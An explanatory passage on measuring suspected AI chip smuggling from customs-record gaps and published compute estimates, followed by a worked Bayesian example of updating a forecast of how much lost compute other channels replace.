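Customs records are most useful when two countries' figures for the same trade disagree. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof, because countries can record the same shipment differently. It published the finding in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended.

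Published estimates of compute also change when the actual amount has not. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its worldwide total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Comparing the editions from before and after the correction would show a fall in compute that did not occur.

Revisions can be very large. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of chips were smuggled that year, but its later median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. Smuggling had probably grown, but CNAS also had much better evidence by then. Even so, CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up anywhere from 1 to 40 percent of China's training compute, with a median of 10 percent.

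### Updating an offset share

Bayes' rule determines how much to revise a forecast. The forecaster lists possible offset shares with their probabilities, then multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that share were correct. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities.

Suppose the question is the offset share for the November rule at the end of 2027. In May 2027 the forecaster learns that renting an Nvidia chip costs at least 50 percent more in China than in the United States. A premium that large is more likely if other channels have replaced little of the lost compute. With invented probabilities:

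| Offset share | Probability before | Chance of such a premium | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.32 | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 0.20 | 36% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | 7% |

The products add up to 0.56. The expected offset share falls from 36 to 30 percent. If the rule initially removes 525,000 H100-equivalents, the expected net loss therefore rises from 336,000 to about 368,000. If there had been no such premium, the expected share would have risen to 44 percent.

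The third column takes the most judgement. A popular new Chinese model could also push up rental prices, even if smugglers and domestic factories had replaced much of the lost supply. If allowing for that possibility raises the three chances to 90, 70 and 50 percent, the same premium lowers the expected share only to 33 percent. Forecasters should write these chances down before they see the price, because afterwards it is easy to choose chances that justify the old forecast.

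Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice when indicators are related. If the resale price of smuggled servers jumps in the same week as rents, both changes probably come from the same shortage. A forecaster who treated the price jump as independent evidence and used the chances in the table would lower the expected share from 30 to 26 percent, despite having learned almost nothing new.
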